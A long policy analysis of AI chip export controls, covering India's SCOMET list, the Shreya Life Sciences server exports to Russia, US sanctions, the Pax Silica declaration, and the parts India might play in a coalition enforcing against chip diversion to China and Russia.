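Many developing countries have long objected to export controls written by small groups of richer ones. In December 2021 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese-sponsored resolution on international cooperation on peaceful uses of technology. It expressed concern about undue restrictions on exports to developing countries and urged states not to keep restrictions that conflicted with their treaty obligations. Most Western governments voted against it, and developing countries were not united behind it, since fewer than half of the UN's members voted in favour.

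China's foreign ministry has complained more sharply, calling the November 2026 rule "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026), and accusing Washington of interfering in China's trade with other countries. China also brought a case against the American chip controls at the World Trade Organization (WTO) in December 2022. The United States replied that the WTO was the wrong place to judge national security measures.

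The legal case against requiring a UN mandate is fairly strong. No general rule of international law requires a state to get Security Council approval before restricting its own exports. World trade rules limit export restrictions but make an exception for essential security interests, though governments dispute its scope. The treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons promise access to technology for peaceful purposes, but no comparable treaty covers AI chips. China's position is also inconsistent, because its October 2025 rare-earth rules applied to foreign-made goods without a UN mandate.

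These replies do not answer the complaint about access, since transit countries had no vote on the licence rules their companies must follow. Singapore joined the controls on Russia without a UN mandate. A coalition could win more such support by letting transit countries help write the rules and by guaranteeing quick licences for ordinary civilian users. General Assembly votes indicate how many governments could defend cooperation with Washington to their own citizens, though the votes have no direct effect on customs work.

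### Whether enforcement speeds up Chinese chipmaking

Some critics argue that enforcement is self-defeating, because Chinese companies that cannot get Nvidia's processors will buy Huawei's, and the revenue will help Huawei catch up. The Trump administration has used a version of this argument to defend licensed sales. David Sacks, who led its AI policy, argued that American chips in China could slow the rise of domestic rivals (Newser's *US Allows Nvidia to Sell Advanced AI Chips to China*). If he is right, Malaysian customs officers may slightly help Huawei when they seize H200s bound for China.

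This effect should be small while Chinese factories are already selling every good AI chip they can make. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that the American policy would allow sales of just under a million H200s, more than twice as many as the comparable chips Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026.

Huawei's output of AI chips has been growing quickly. Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading Ascend 910C chips in 2026. Each has about four-fifths of the processing speed of an H200, so together they would match roughly 480,000 H200s. These are forecasts and plans, so actual output in 2026 could differ a good deal.

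Chinese buyers still want Nvidia's chips. According to a Reuters report cited by Forkast, they ordered more than two million H200s, worth over $50 billion, after the January 2026 decision. The Decoder's *Ten Chinese firms including ByteDance reportedly get US clearance for AI chips* notes that China's domestic chips remain scarce and slower than American ones. In a letter opposing the sales, John Moolenaar, chair of the House committee on China, called the H200 "generations beyond" China's domestic capabilities (Moolenaar, 2025).

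The Chinese government, however, is holding those buyers back. In February its regulators began issuing permits to buy 400,000 H200s, then hesitated, according to Domino Theory's *Nvidia's AI Chips Finding New Customers*. Tang and Tran say some approvals reportedly also required buying domestic chips, under a "70:30" ratio. They expect Beijing to use imported chips as a stopgap while its own industry grows. FDD (2026), from a hawkish Washington think tank, likewise argues that H200 sales give China time to switch to domestic chips.

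China would probably continue its drive for self-sufficiency whether or not Malaysia intercepted more servers. Enforcement may still strengthen that drive over several years by making investors more confident that Chinese chips will find buyers. Controls on chipmaking equipment counteract this by limiting how fast Chinese factories can expand. That makes Dutch and Japanese cooperation more valuable to a coalition that is also closing smuggling routes.

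The benefit of keeping Nvidia's chips out of China will shrink as Chinese chips improve, while the cost to transit countries may not. Members should therefore agree to review their commitments every year or two. They could track the premium that buyers in China pay for smuggled chips. If that premium disappeared while legal imports stayed low and seizures stayed high, Chinese buyers would probably have found good enough substitutes, and the coalition would have a weaker case for asking Malaysia to keep paying for inspections.

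## India's export control law and record

India has most of the legal powers that an enforcement partner needs. Its control list has covered advanced AI chips since October 2025, which puts it ahead of Singapore and apparently Malaysia. India's willingness to use these powers is harder to judge. In the best-known case, an Indian company sent about $300 million of AI servers to Russia, and the Indian government said no Indian law had been broken.

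### From target to member

In November 1984 India and the United States signed a memorandum of understanding on sensitive technology. India promised that its buyers would not re-export American goods without permission, and its ministries issued import certificates to that effect, much as neutral countries did for the United States during the Cold War. In return India got somewhat better access to American technology. The United States approved the sale of a Cray supercomputer for weather forecasting, but only after refusing to sell a faster model.

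India tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, and American law required sanctions in response. By the end of the year the Commerce Department had put about 200 Indian organisations on its Entity List. President George W. Bush waived most of the sanctions in September 2001, but some Indian space and defence research bodies stayed on the list until January 2011.

For most of this period India belonged to none of the four main export control groups, according to an old Nautilus Institute factsheet, *Non-State Nuclear Proliferation*, but it developed its own controls. The Directorate General of Foreign Trade's official guide for exporters, the *Handbook on India's Strategic Trade Control System* (2026), dates the government's first control list to 1995. In 2005 parliament passed a law on weapons of mass destruction. India later joined three of the groups: the Missile Technology Control Regime in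 June 2016, the Wassenaar Arrangement in December 2017, and the Australia Group, which deals with chemical and biological items, in January 2018. In August 2018 the United States moved India into the group of countries that can receive many dual-use goods without individual licences.

India is still not a member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which admits members by consensus. China has opposed India's application on the grounds that India has not signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. India's exclusion makes little difference to AI chips, because the group deals with nuclear goods and India's control list already follows its rules. The years that Indian organizations spent on the US Entity List probably matter more, since they gave Indian officials a lasting reason to distrust controls written by a few supplier countries.

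### How an exporter gets a licence

India's control list is called SCOMET, short for Special Chemicals, Organisms, Materials, Equipment and Technologies. It has nine categories, numbered 0 to 8. The Department of Atomic Energy licenses the nuclear items in Category 0, and the defence ministry licenses the munitions in Category 6. The Directorate General of Foreign Trade (DGFT), part of the commerce ministry, licenses everything else, including AI chips.

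An exporter applies for a licence online with the purchase order, the technical specification, a diagram of the supply chain and an end-use certificate from every company in that chain. A committee from several ministries normally meets once a month to consider whether the end user is credible and whether the goods might be diverted in transit. It also weighs India's security, foreign policy and treaty commitments. Indian embassies can question the buyer, and the Directorate General of Foreign Trade lists failure to answer them as a reason for refusing a licence.

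If an exporter wants to send more of the same item to the same companies for the same use, DGFT issues a new licence within about a week, without consulting the committee. This suits a chemical plant that buys the same solvent every year. But a front company could get approval for ten AI servers and then apply for several hundred, although it would have to declare the most it could use in a year.

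### AI chips on the list

DGFT published a new Category 7, for emerging technologies, on 23 September 2025, and it took effect a month later. The category had been empty until then, as Majumder and Srivastava (2025), in *SCOMET Update*, explain. Two entries in the Ministry of External Affairs' *SCOMET List* (2025) matter here:

- **7A302** covers any integrated circuit with a total processing performance of 6,000 or more, calculated with the same formula that BIS uses.
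- **7A402** covers computers, electronic assemblies and components that contain at least one such chip.

An H100 scores 15,824, so exporting the chip, or any server containing one, from India now requires a licence. The older A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 312 × 16 = 4,992, which is above the main American threshold of 4,800 but below the Indian one. An Indian reseller could therefore send A100s to China without breaching either entry, and at least one Chinese state-owned institute has recently been buying them.

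India seems to have gone beyond the multilateral lists with its new category, which resembles the items that the EU adopted in 2025 after Russia blocked them at Wassenaar. This is notable because India buys so much Russian oil and weaponry. DGFT gives non-proliferation and resilient supply chains as its reasons, and crediting American pressure would be a guess.

The two entries cover hardware, so a Chinese company that rents H100s in a Mumbai data centre needs no Indian licence under them. But the export control chapter of Indian law applies to "goods, services and technology", so the government might be able to add computing services by notification, without a new statute. Many transit countries lack this possible starting point.

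### Transit, brokering and unlisted goods

The Government of India's *Weapons of Mass Destruction and Their Delivery Systems* Act (2005) is the main criminal law in this field. It introduced controls on transit, trans-shipment, brokering and "re-transfer", according to an explanatory note published by the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency. The act is mostly about WMD, but in 2010 parliament extended it to other controlled goods through an amendment to India's main trade law, reproduced in lawx.in's *Section 14A of The Foreign Trade (Development and Regulation) Act, 1992*.

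Indian law defines transit and trans-shipment narrowly. Goods are in transit only if they leave India on the same ship, aircraft or lorry that brought them, without being unloaded. Trans-shipment means unloading them and sending them on under a shipping document that runs between two foreign places and names no recipient in India. When an Indian company imports a server and sells it abroad, neither definition applies, and the sale is an ordinary export. Re-transfer covers what happens after goods leave India. If an Indian company sells a server to a dealer in Dubai, and the dealer sends it to Shenzhen, India claims legal control over the second leg too.

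The table shows how these rules seem to apply to AI chips today.

| Transaction | Is an Indian licence needed? |
|---|---|
| An Indian company imports H100 servers from Malaysia and sells them to Russia or China | Yes, since 23 October 2025 |
| The same company sells A100 servers | Not under the two new entries |
| A Malaysian dealer flies H100 servers to China through Delhi, changing planes there | Yes, on the wording of the law |
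| A broker in Mumbai arranges a sale of H100s from Malaysia to China | Unclear, because the goods never touch India |
| A Chinese company rents H100s in Mumbai | Not under the two new entries |

India also has two versions of a catch-all control. The statutory one, in lawx.in's *Section 14C of The Foreign Trade (Development and Regulation) Act, 1992*, forbids exporting anything that the exporter knows is meant for WMD or the missiles that carry them. The broader version, in the government's trade policy, applies when an exporter has "reason to believe" there is a risk of WMD or military end use, and it lets DGFT refuse the export or require a licence. That would cover a server bound for a Russian arms factory. But a defendant could argue that a court should follow the narrower statute.

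The penalties can be heavy. DGFT can fine an exporter up to five times the value of the goods and cancel the registration that every Indian trader needs. By comparison, Malaysia's maximum fine for a company is about $5 million, however large the shipment. Under the 2005 act, a person who exports controlled goods without permission faces six months to five years in prison for a first offence, and company officers can be personally liable. A false document carries a separate fine of at least 500,000 rupees (less than $6,000) or five times the value of the goods, whichever is greater.

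India's export control law does not make it an offence to break American re-export rules. An Indian company that sends H100 servers to Russia without a DGFT licence breaks both Indian and American law. If DGFT approved the sale, the company would break only American law. DGFT does consider foreign rules for some goods. Before granting a bulk licence to re-export telecommunications equipment, it asks for any export licence from the country that supplied the equipment. Its handbook has no such requirement for AI chips.

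### The servers that went to Russia

Lin, Srivastava and colleagues reported in Bloomberg in October 2024 (*How Mumbai drugmaker is helping Putin get Nvidia AI chips*) that Shreya Life Sciences, a Mumbai drug company, had exported 1,111 of Dell's most advanced servers to Russia between April and August of that year. They used shipment records compiled by two commercial trade-data firms.

Shreya started in Moscow in 1995 as a distributor of medicines, and it sold Russia about $22 million worth of them between January 2022 and August 2024. According to The Decoder, the servers it sold in five months were worth around $300 million, more than 13 times as much.

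The servers were PowerEdge XE9680s, at about $270,000 each. Each holds eight AI processors, either Nvidia H100s or AMD MI300Xs, for a total of almost 9,000. The servers' total value is more than 20 times that of all the shipments to China that C4ADS traced through India, Vietnam and Malaysia. Tom's Hardware's *Indian firms secretly funneled AMD, Nvidia AI GPUs to Russia* names the buyers as two Russian companies, Main Chain and I.S, and traces the servers back to Malaysia. It also reports that Shreya began exports of this kind in September 2022, a few months after Western governments cut off Russia's supply.

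Shreya did not respond to the allegations, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Indian pharm co. exports Dell Technologies' servers to Russia despite intl. restrictions*.

The press generally described the trade as legal in India. India carries out sanctions imposed by the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto, and had not joined the American and European measures. The new entries for AI chips came a year later.

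The servers may have needed a licence after all, under India's older entry for fast computers, 8A403. ELP's *SCOMET Update 2025* (2025), a law firm's summary, shows that DGFT revised this entry in the same 2025 update. The matching Wassenaar entry sets a limit of 70 "weighted teraflops", measured on 64-bit numbers, and eight H100s working together reach about 245 on the usual weighting. If India's entry worked the same way in 2024, it may have covered the servers. The catch-all for military use might also have applied, but only if Shreya had reason to suspect that the two trading companies were buying for the Russian military.

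### American sanctions and India's reply

On 30 October 2024, three days after the Bloomberg report, the United States sanctioned 275 people and companies in 17 jurisdictions, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Takes Aim at Third-Country Sanctions Evaders and Russian Producers* (2024). *OFAC Casts Wide Net with Sanctions Against Russia-Linked Indian Targets* (Dalling, Bhabha and colleagues, 2024) reports that the targets included 19 Indian companies and two Indian nationals. Another law firm, Clifford Chance, counts only 15 Indian companies in *Red Flags and Blacklists* (2025).

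The list included Shreya, which the Treasury said had sent Russia hundreds of shipments of American-branded technology since 2023. The Treasury valued them at tens of millions of dollars, far less than Bloomberg's figure for five months. The sanctions still allowed Shreya's original business, since OFAC (2024), the Treasury's sanctions office, said Americans could keep dealing with the company under an existing licence for food and medicine. Another Indian company, Futrevo, had allegedly supplied parts to the Russian maker of Orlan drones.

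The United States had listed Indian companies before October, but on a smaller scale. BW Businessworld's *How US Sanctions Against Russia Affect Indian Businesses* mentions Si2 Microsystems, listed in November 2023 over American integrated circuits, and Crynofist Aviation, listed in February 2024. Voice of America reported that an American official told reporters Washington had been "very direct and blunt" with India and wanted to stop the trend early. In November, American prosecutors indicted an Indian man for allegedly conspiring to export controlled aviation parts to Russia. The indictment was effective because agents had arrested him when he flew to Miami.

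The Indian foreign ministry's spokesperson, Randhir Jaiswal, responded on 2 November that it was "our understanding" that the companies and transactions "are not in violation of Indian laws", according to BW Businessworld's *Sanctioned Firms by US Not in Violation of Indian Law*. He also cited India's membership of the three export control groups. Membership of Wassenaar is a weak defence, because a member can sell to Russia without breaching the arrangement.

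The rest of the statement was more accommodating. The ministry promised to "sensitise" Indian companies to export controls and to warn them about new foreign measures that could affect them. The Wire's *US-Accused Entities Don't Violate India Law* notes that Jaiswal did not repeat India's usual objection to unilateral sanctions. But the government's legal position did not change. Conventus Law records that on 20 December a junior foreign minister told parliament the exports had complied with Indian law and India's international obligations.

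The promised outreach included a national conference on strategic trade in 2026, with sessions on semiconductors and advanced computing, according to TaxTMI, an Indian tax and trade law site. The January 2026 handbook also has a procedure for companies to report their own violations, including exports of listed goods without a licence. A company that does so may receive a lower penalty, unless customs or DGFT has already contacted it.

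### What happened to the trade

India's exports of listed electronics to Russia fell sharply after the Treasury's warning in 2024, so pressure on banks probably had a more immediate effect than the outreach. It is unclear how far server shipments had fallen by 2026.

Shipment records will also be less reliable from now on. Bloomberg could find the Dell servers because someone had declared them by name, as a trader who thought the sale was legal would be expected to do. Since October 2025, an exporter without a licence has had a reason to declare the same servers as something else. A drop in recorded exports could mean that the trade has stopped, that it has moved to another country, or that more exporters are making false declarations.

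### Cargo for Pakistan

India's customs officers have stopped controlled goods in transit, at least those bound for Pakistan. In February 2020 officers at Kandla, in Gujarat, held a ship sailing from China to Karachi and removed an industrial autoclave, a pressure oven that can help make missile motors. In January 2024 officers near Mumbai took an Italian-made machine tool off another ship sailing from China to Karachi. Pakistan said the tool was an ordinary commercial import. A few months later officers at a port near Chennai seized a Chinese shipment of a tear-gas chemical on the SCOMET control list, reportedly using the 2005 act.

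These cases show that Indian officers can find a controlled item among thousands of containers and will hold it without a UN resolution about that buyer. They had a strong motive and probably had good intelligence. India also bans imports from Pakistan and the transit of Pakistani goods, as Global Sanctions notes, although no UN measure requires it to. So India objects to applying other countries' unilateral restrictions but is willing to impose its own.

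Russia is an old partner of India and a major arms supplier, so Indian officials may see little harm to India in selling it computers. China is a military rival with which India fought a deadly border clash in 2020, which gives India its own security reason to keep H100s from going there. The Shreya case may therefore make India look less willing to police chips for China than it is.

Outsiders have little evidence with which to test that. DGFT's handbook describes the penalties in detail and puts membership of the customs service's trusted-trader scheme at nearly 5,000 companies, but it gives no figures for licences refused, fines or prosecutions. The most useful data would be the number of applications under 7A302 and 7A402, the number DGFT refused, and the intended destinations of the refused chips.

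## Deciding what part India could play

India could play one of four parts in an enforcement coalition. It could be a trusted buyer that guards the chips in its own data centres, or a transit country that controls re-exports. It could become a full member that shares records and investigates cases for other governments. Or it could stay outside and cooperate case by case, much as it does now. Guarding its own chips and controlling re-exports suit India best, because both mostly involve enforcing Indian rules on companies in India. Full membership would soon bring up India's disagreement with its partners over Russia.

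### India's standing as a buyer

BIS has treated India as a favoured destination since August 2018, when it made India the 37th country in the top group for the Strategic Trade Authorization exception. Exporters can send many sensitive dual-use items to countries in that group without individual licences, as long as the buyer first accepts written conditions on re-export. Most of the other countries belonged to all four main export control regimes, whereas India had joined only three. By January 2025 Washington had also updated its missile-technology export policy, a change that would allow more licensing for joint space projects, according to the White House's *The United States and India Committed to Strengthening Strategic Technology Partnership* (2025).

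The AI Diffusion Rule of the same month nevertheless put India in the middle tier, alongside Malaysia and the UAE. In *Do the AI Diffusion Rules mean India cannot get more than 50,000*, written for the Bengaluru think tank Takshashila, Sahu and Rao (2025) calculated that an Indian company with national approval could have had 100,000 H100s by the end of 2025, 270,000 by the end of 2026 and 320,000 by the end of 2027. The company would have had to meet strict American cybersecurity standards and keep its supply chain independent of China.

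The national cap of 50,000 H100s for companies without that approval was no immediate obstacle, since the government's own AI programme planned to deploy only 10,000 to 18,000 processors, but it would have become one as data centres grew. Running 50,000 H100s takes about 70 megawatts, and Google alone plans a gigawatt-scale AI hub in Visakhapatnam, though as an American company it would have had its own allowance. Sahu and Rao also warned that re-exports to Russia through Indian companies might bring tighter limits.

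The November 2026 rule treats India better than its competitors in South-East Asia. India is neither one of the five named countries nor in the older country groups for which BIS restored a licence requirement, so an Indian company can buy H100s for Indian customers without a country licence. An expert interviewed for Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use* (2026) said the four South-East Asian countries face curbs because they acted as transshipment networks. C4ADS found diverted shipments passing through India too, but the known volumes are much smaller than Malaysia's.

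Several American requirements still apply in India:

- A data centre in Mumbai needs a licence if it provides Chinese companies with more computing power than about 759 H100s. If it was already doing so before the rule, it has until 17 February 2027 to get one.
- An operator with linked sites in Mumbai and Johor has to add their Chinese business together.
- A company with a Chinese parent needs a licence to receive advanced chips in India.
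- An Indian company needs a licence to send its chips on to Malaysia or Singapore, unless the recipient is a qualifying American company.
- A server maker in India cannot rely on the usual exemption for products with a small American share if it knows that the server is going to a data centre covered by the rule, as Morrison Foerster explain.

India's chip designers also avoid the new restriction on manufacturing chips designed in South-East Asia. That matters because nearly all of the 25 largest companies that design chips without making them have a design centre in India, according to Takshashila's *Should the US Sell Advanced GPUs to China?* (2026).

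Patrika (2026), a Hindi newspaper, suggests that restrictions on South-East Asia could help India become a data-centre hub, with Reliance, Adani and Tata all building AI infrastructure. Smugglers may also see an opportunity in India, because BIS will see the name of every future buyer in Malaysia that needs a country licence but won't see the names of most buyers in India. If diversion moves there, the Commerce Secretary can add India to the list.

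### What India signed in 2026

On 20 February 2026, during an AI summit in New Delhi, India signed the Pax Silica declaration and a bilateral addendum, the India-US AI Opportunity Partnership. PIO TV's *India-US Ai Opportunity Partnership After India Joins Pax Silica Initiative* names the signatories as S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant in India's electronics ministry; Sergio Gor, the American ambassador; and Jacob Helberg of the State Department. The two governments said in their joint statement, reproduced in Kerala Kaumudi's *Crucial joint announcement India and the US emerging as key strategic partners*, that AI should rest on "trusted collaboration, economic security, and free enterprise". India's foreign ministry called the signing a milestone and listed "trusted compute" among the shared commitments, according to News On AIR's *MEA calls Pax Silica Declaration and India-US AI Opportunity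 Partnership a milestone* (2026).

Trade talks had made it easier for India to join Pax Silica. Roy (2026), in *India joins U.S. ‘Pax Silica’ semiconductor alliance easing tariff and energy tensions*, reports that President Trump had just promised to cut tariffs on India from 25 to 18 percent and to drop a further 25 percent levy over Russian oil, after Prime Minister Modi agreed to stop buying it. On the day India signed, the US Supreme Court ruled against the emergency tariffs. India still signed the San Francisco Declaration in November, according to the State Department release quoted by Times of Oman, so tariff relief was probably not its only motive.

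These texts don't oblige India to inspect anything or promise it any chips. Takshashila argues that membership does not guarantee access to chips at particular volumes and prices, so India should prioritize those terms in negotiations.

### Access against autonomy

Raja Mohan (2026), in *India and the United States*, makes the case for moving closer to Washington. He argues that no other partner can offer India as much computing power, scientific research or private innovation, and he thinks Trump is in effect upgrading India from its middle-tier status. *Hyperscaler Heaven?* (October 2026), by the American research firm Rhodium Group, counts more than $300 billion of investment commitments to Indian data centres over the past year. It concludes that a country hosting so much foreign computing power cannot be neutral.

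Many Indian analysts are more cautious. *India Joins Pax Silica*, published in India's World, argues that a coalition could impose export controls that constrain India's ties with countries outside it. The article overlooks Singapore when it calls India the first member without an American defence treaty, but this error does not affect its point about export controls. Krishnan told partners in June that countries should avoid depending too much on any single source (South Asian Herald, 2026). He did not name the United States, though India's AI industry depends heavily on American chips and software.

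In *India Signs the Pax Silica*, written for Carnegie India, the Carnegie Endowment's New Delhi centre, Bhandari (2026) welcomes the declaration and notes that it imposes no licensing requirement. Bhandari nevertheless expects India to keep hedging and wants assurances that Washington will not arbitrarily withdraw US technology. According to Bhandari, if India excluded Chinese suppliers from its AI industry, as it excluded Huawei from its telecoms networks, it would do so "not at the behest of Washington".

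Takshashila goes further and advises India to be wary of endorsing the American controls at all. India buys chips and AI models from others and earns its money by using them, so it benefits from having several competing suppliers. Chinese companies release many of their models for anyone to download, and Indian developers build on them. If the controls held China back, India would depend more on the United States, whose terms change with each administration.

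Part of this argument is convincing. The United States wrote the Diffusion Rule, abandoned it after four months and took another 18 months to remove it formally, which is a poor basis for planning a data centre. The claim that denying chips has failed to limit China's AI is weaker. Takshashila relies heavily on the example of DeepSeek, but DeepSeek trained its best-known model on Nvidia H800s, which Chinese companies could buy lawfully until October 2023. Takshashila also accepts that some Chinese companies are probably short of computing power. By its own analysis, India would keep getting open Chinese models whether China used American chips or its own.

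Takshashila is asking whether the United States should sell chips to China. India can doubt that US limits on those sales are wise and still stop traders from smuggling chips through Mumbai, because smuggling puts India's own access to chips at risk. The objection to enforcing another country's unilateral rules has also weakened. H100s have been on India's own control list since October 2025, so an Indian officer who stops an unlicensed shipment of them to Shenzhen is enforcing Indian law.

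The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recorded "a strong view" that export controls should not apply to models whose weights anyone can download, and Takshashila wants India to resist any coalition that restricts them. Partners who want India's help with hardware controls should leave open models out of the agreement.

### Whether rivalry with China helps

India might police diversion to China strictly because the two countries are rivals, even if it tolerates sales to Russia. There is good evidence that India is strict with China, but nearly all of it concerns Chinese technology coming into India. Rhodium describes India as having flexible national security powers and being willing to use them against Chinese technology firms. Excluding Huawei protects Indian networks from a foreign supplier, whereas stopping an Indian reseller from sending Nvidia servers to Shenzhen protects India only indirectly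 and costs an Indian company a sale.

Trade records do not settle the matter. The servers that investigators traced from India to Russia were worth far more than the chips they traced to China, but anyone supplying China had more reason to hide it. Most of these shipments also happened before India listed the chips, so they are weak evidence of how officials would use the new entries.

India also has reasons to go easy on China. Interruptions in its supply of Chinese rare-earth magnets have hurt its car and electronics industries, and Rhodium thinks Beijing has room to escalate. India also has an incentive to rent spare computing capacity to Chinese companies. Rhodium found that India's domestic capacity was severely underused even at subsidised prices, and expected Chinese AI developers to want the surplus for as long as American rules allowed it. BIS closed most of this gap in the rules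 three weeks later, but Chinese companies can still rent several hundred processors at each of many unconnected sites.

On Russia, India has yielded to pressure on its trade and banks, but seldom to argument. It is therefore plausible but unproven that India would restrict exports to China more readily than exports to Russia. If its rivalry with China matters, India's unpublished licensing figures should show that it refuses licences for China and Hong Kong much more often than for Russia.

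### Singapore, the UAE and India

All three countries signed the San Francisco Declaration, yet BIS treats them differently.

| | India | Singapore | UAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country licence for AI chips | No | Yes, since November 2026 | Yes, first imposed in 2023 |
| Own controls on AI chips | H100s and better since October 2025 | Only chips that meet multilateral specifications | Promised closer alignment with American rules |
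| Controls on Russia | None beyond UN sanctions | Its own, since 2022 | None beyond UN sanctions |
| What it most wants | Reliable access and investment | Its reputation as a trusted hub | Very large numbers of chips |
| Chinese data-centre business | Apparently small so far | Substantial across the region | Its leading AI company cut its Chinese ties |

Diplomatic alignment seems to matter least, since Singapore helped found Pax Silica and still appeared on the November list. The UAE has no rivalry with China and signed both texts, but the largest concession there came from G42, which wanted American chips. A country's need for something the exporter can withhold appears to predict its behaviour better than the agreements it has signed or its foreign policy.

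Garcia Herrero describes a South-East Asian rental market that Chinese firms dominate, so data centres there would lose existing tenants if their governments cooperated. India has about 1.5 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, roughly as much as Malaysia, and is expanding mainly with American and Indian money. It can turn down large Chinese tenants before its operators come to rely on them, which is much easier than evicting them.

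A country also needs an offence in its own law that its officers can act on. India has one for the most important chips, but Singapore still does not. So India is better suited than Singapore to stopping diversion to China, at least on paper, but less suited to stopping diversion to Russia.

### Guarding the chips in India

A trusted buyer has to know where its chips are and who uses them. India has an unusually convenient way to require this, because its data-centre boom depends partly on a 20-year tax holiday. The government could give the tax break only to operators that list their chips' serial numbers, name their large tenants and those tenants' ultimate owners, and accept random inspections by Indian officials. It would need a separate rule for smaller operators that did not want the tax break.

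India would gain evidence to show BIS if Washington considered adding it to the list. Companies might also get chips faster. Nvidia has reportedly drawn up a list of approved customers in parts of Asia, and analysts told Singal (*New rules of AI chip access*, 2026) that Indian buyers could face longer waits even though India was not the main target. Start-ups would suffer most from delays, since they have few lawyers and tight schedules. An official register could spare them proving the same facts to every supplier.

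India's participation would give its partners oversight of a very large stock of AI chips. Rhodium expects India's data center capacity to at least triple within three years, adding about 3 gigawatts. If a third of the added capacity were used for AI chips, it would hold the equivalent of about 700,000 H100s, slightly more than Epoch AI's median estimate of all the AI chips smuggled to China through 2025.

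Signs of failure would include serial numbers missing in random checks, chips registered in India but found in China, and tenants found to have Chinese owners. A group of tenants that each rent just under 759 H100s would also warrant a visit if the same company pays all their bills.

### Controlling re-exports

A register of data centres would not help India catch a trader who imports servers and sends them straight on to Moscow or Shenzhen. To catch such traders, India mostly needs to use its existing law. It should lower the threshold for the chip entry in its export control list from 6,000 to the American 4,800, so that A100s need a licence too, and clarify whether a broker in Mumbai needs a licence to arrange a sale between two other countries. Before approving a re-export, it could ask the exporter for the supplier country's licence, as it already does for some telecoms equipment.

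The trade India would give up is small compared with the investment it is trying to attract. If the exporter made a 5 percent margin on the $300 million of servers sent to Russia, it earned $15 million. If an American licence requirement delayed 1 percent of the $300 billion of data-centre commitments by a year, the delay would cost investors $240 million, assuming an 8 percent cost of capital.

Indian officials will reasonably ask what stops Washington from adding India to the list anyway. The United States could promise to give six months' notice and its reasons before doing so, for as long as India met agreed standards for licensing and inspections. That would provide some of the assurances Bhandari wants and would be a small concession for Washington. Controls at Indian ports and airports would help partners by making it harder for smugglers to move to India from Malaysia or Singapore.

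Comparing chip imports with new AI data-centre capacity would give early warning of diversion. An H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, so a megawatt of capacity supports roughly 700 of them. If customs records showed imports of 70,000 H100s in a year, but operators had opened only 60 megawatts of AI capacity, about 28,000 chips would be unaccounted for. Many might be in warehouses or awaiting electricity, so the gap would be a reason to inspect rather than proof of smuggling. Another bad sign would be a year in which officials refused no applications.

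### Investigating for other governments

As a full member, India would also share shipment records, hold suspect cargo at a partner's request and gather evidence for foreign prosecutors. It would need an office with the authority and staff to answer such requests, and rules for keeping the information confidential. A mutual legal assistance treaty with the United States, in force since 2005, already provides some of the legal basis. Exporting H100s without a licence is now a crime in both countries, so India could not easily refuse help on the ground that nobody had broken an Indian law.

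This part would give partners the most. India could ask for foreign evidence in return and help write the coalition's rules. Rhodium expects New Delhi to also insist on reliable access to the best American AI models, stable tariffs and a strategic role in allied manufacturing. Model access at least concerns AI, but a bargain that depended on tariffs could collapse as quickly as Malaysia's did.

The larger difficulty is that partners would ask about Russia. If India licensed a sale to a Russian company and American prosecutors then wanted the exporter's records, Indian officials would have to either help punish a transaction they had approved, which would be hard to defend in parliament, or refuse and damage the partnership. India would also be more exposed to Chinese retaliation if it investigated for the coalition than if it applied only its own export law. The signs of failure would be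 unanswered requests or information that flowed in only one direction. Singapore's wait for American help shows that such a failure might not be India's fault.

### Cooperating case by case

India could instead remain a signatory in name and decide on each request separately. It would not have to change any law, and it would keep its freedom to deal with Moscow. Partners would get help when Indian interests coincided with theirs, probably more often over China than over Russia, but they could not rely on it. Each request would require a new negotiation, and the servers could be shipped onward before it ended.

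That arrangement is poor for chips in general but tolerable for Russian cases. India could adopt the register and the re-export controls for every destination, and decide case by case on requests for help over Russia until there is more trust. Under this compromise, a server that India licensed for export to Russia could still be sent on to China, so India should at least require proof of delivery for any such sale. The compromise will have failed if American sanctions remain the usual response to Indian sales to Russia, as they were in October 2024, because sanctions come after the servers have been shipped.
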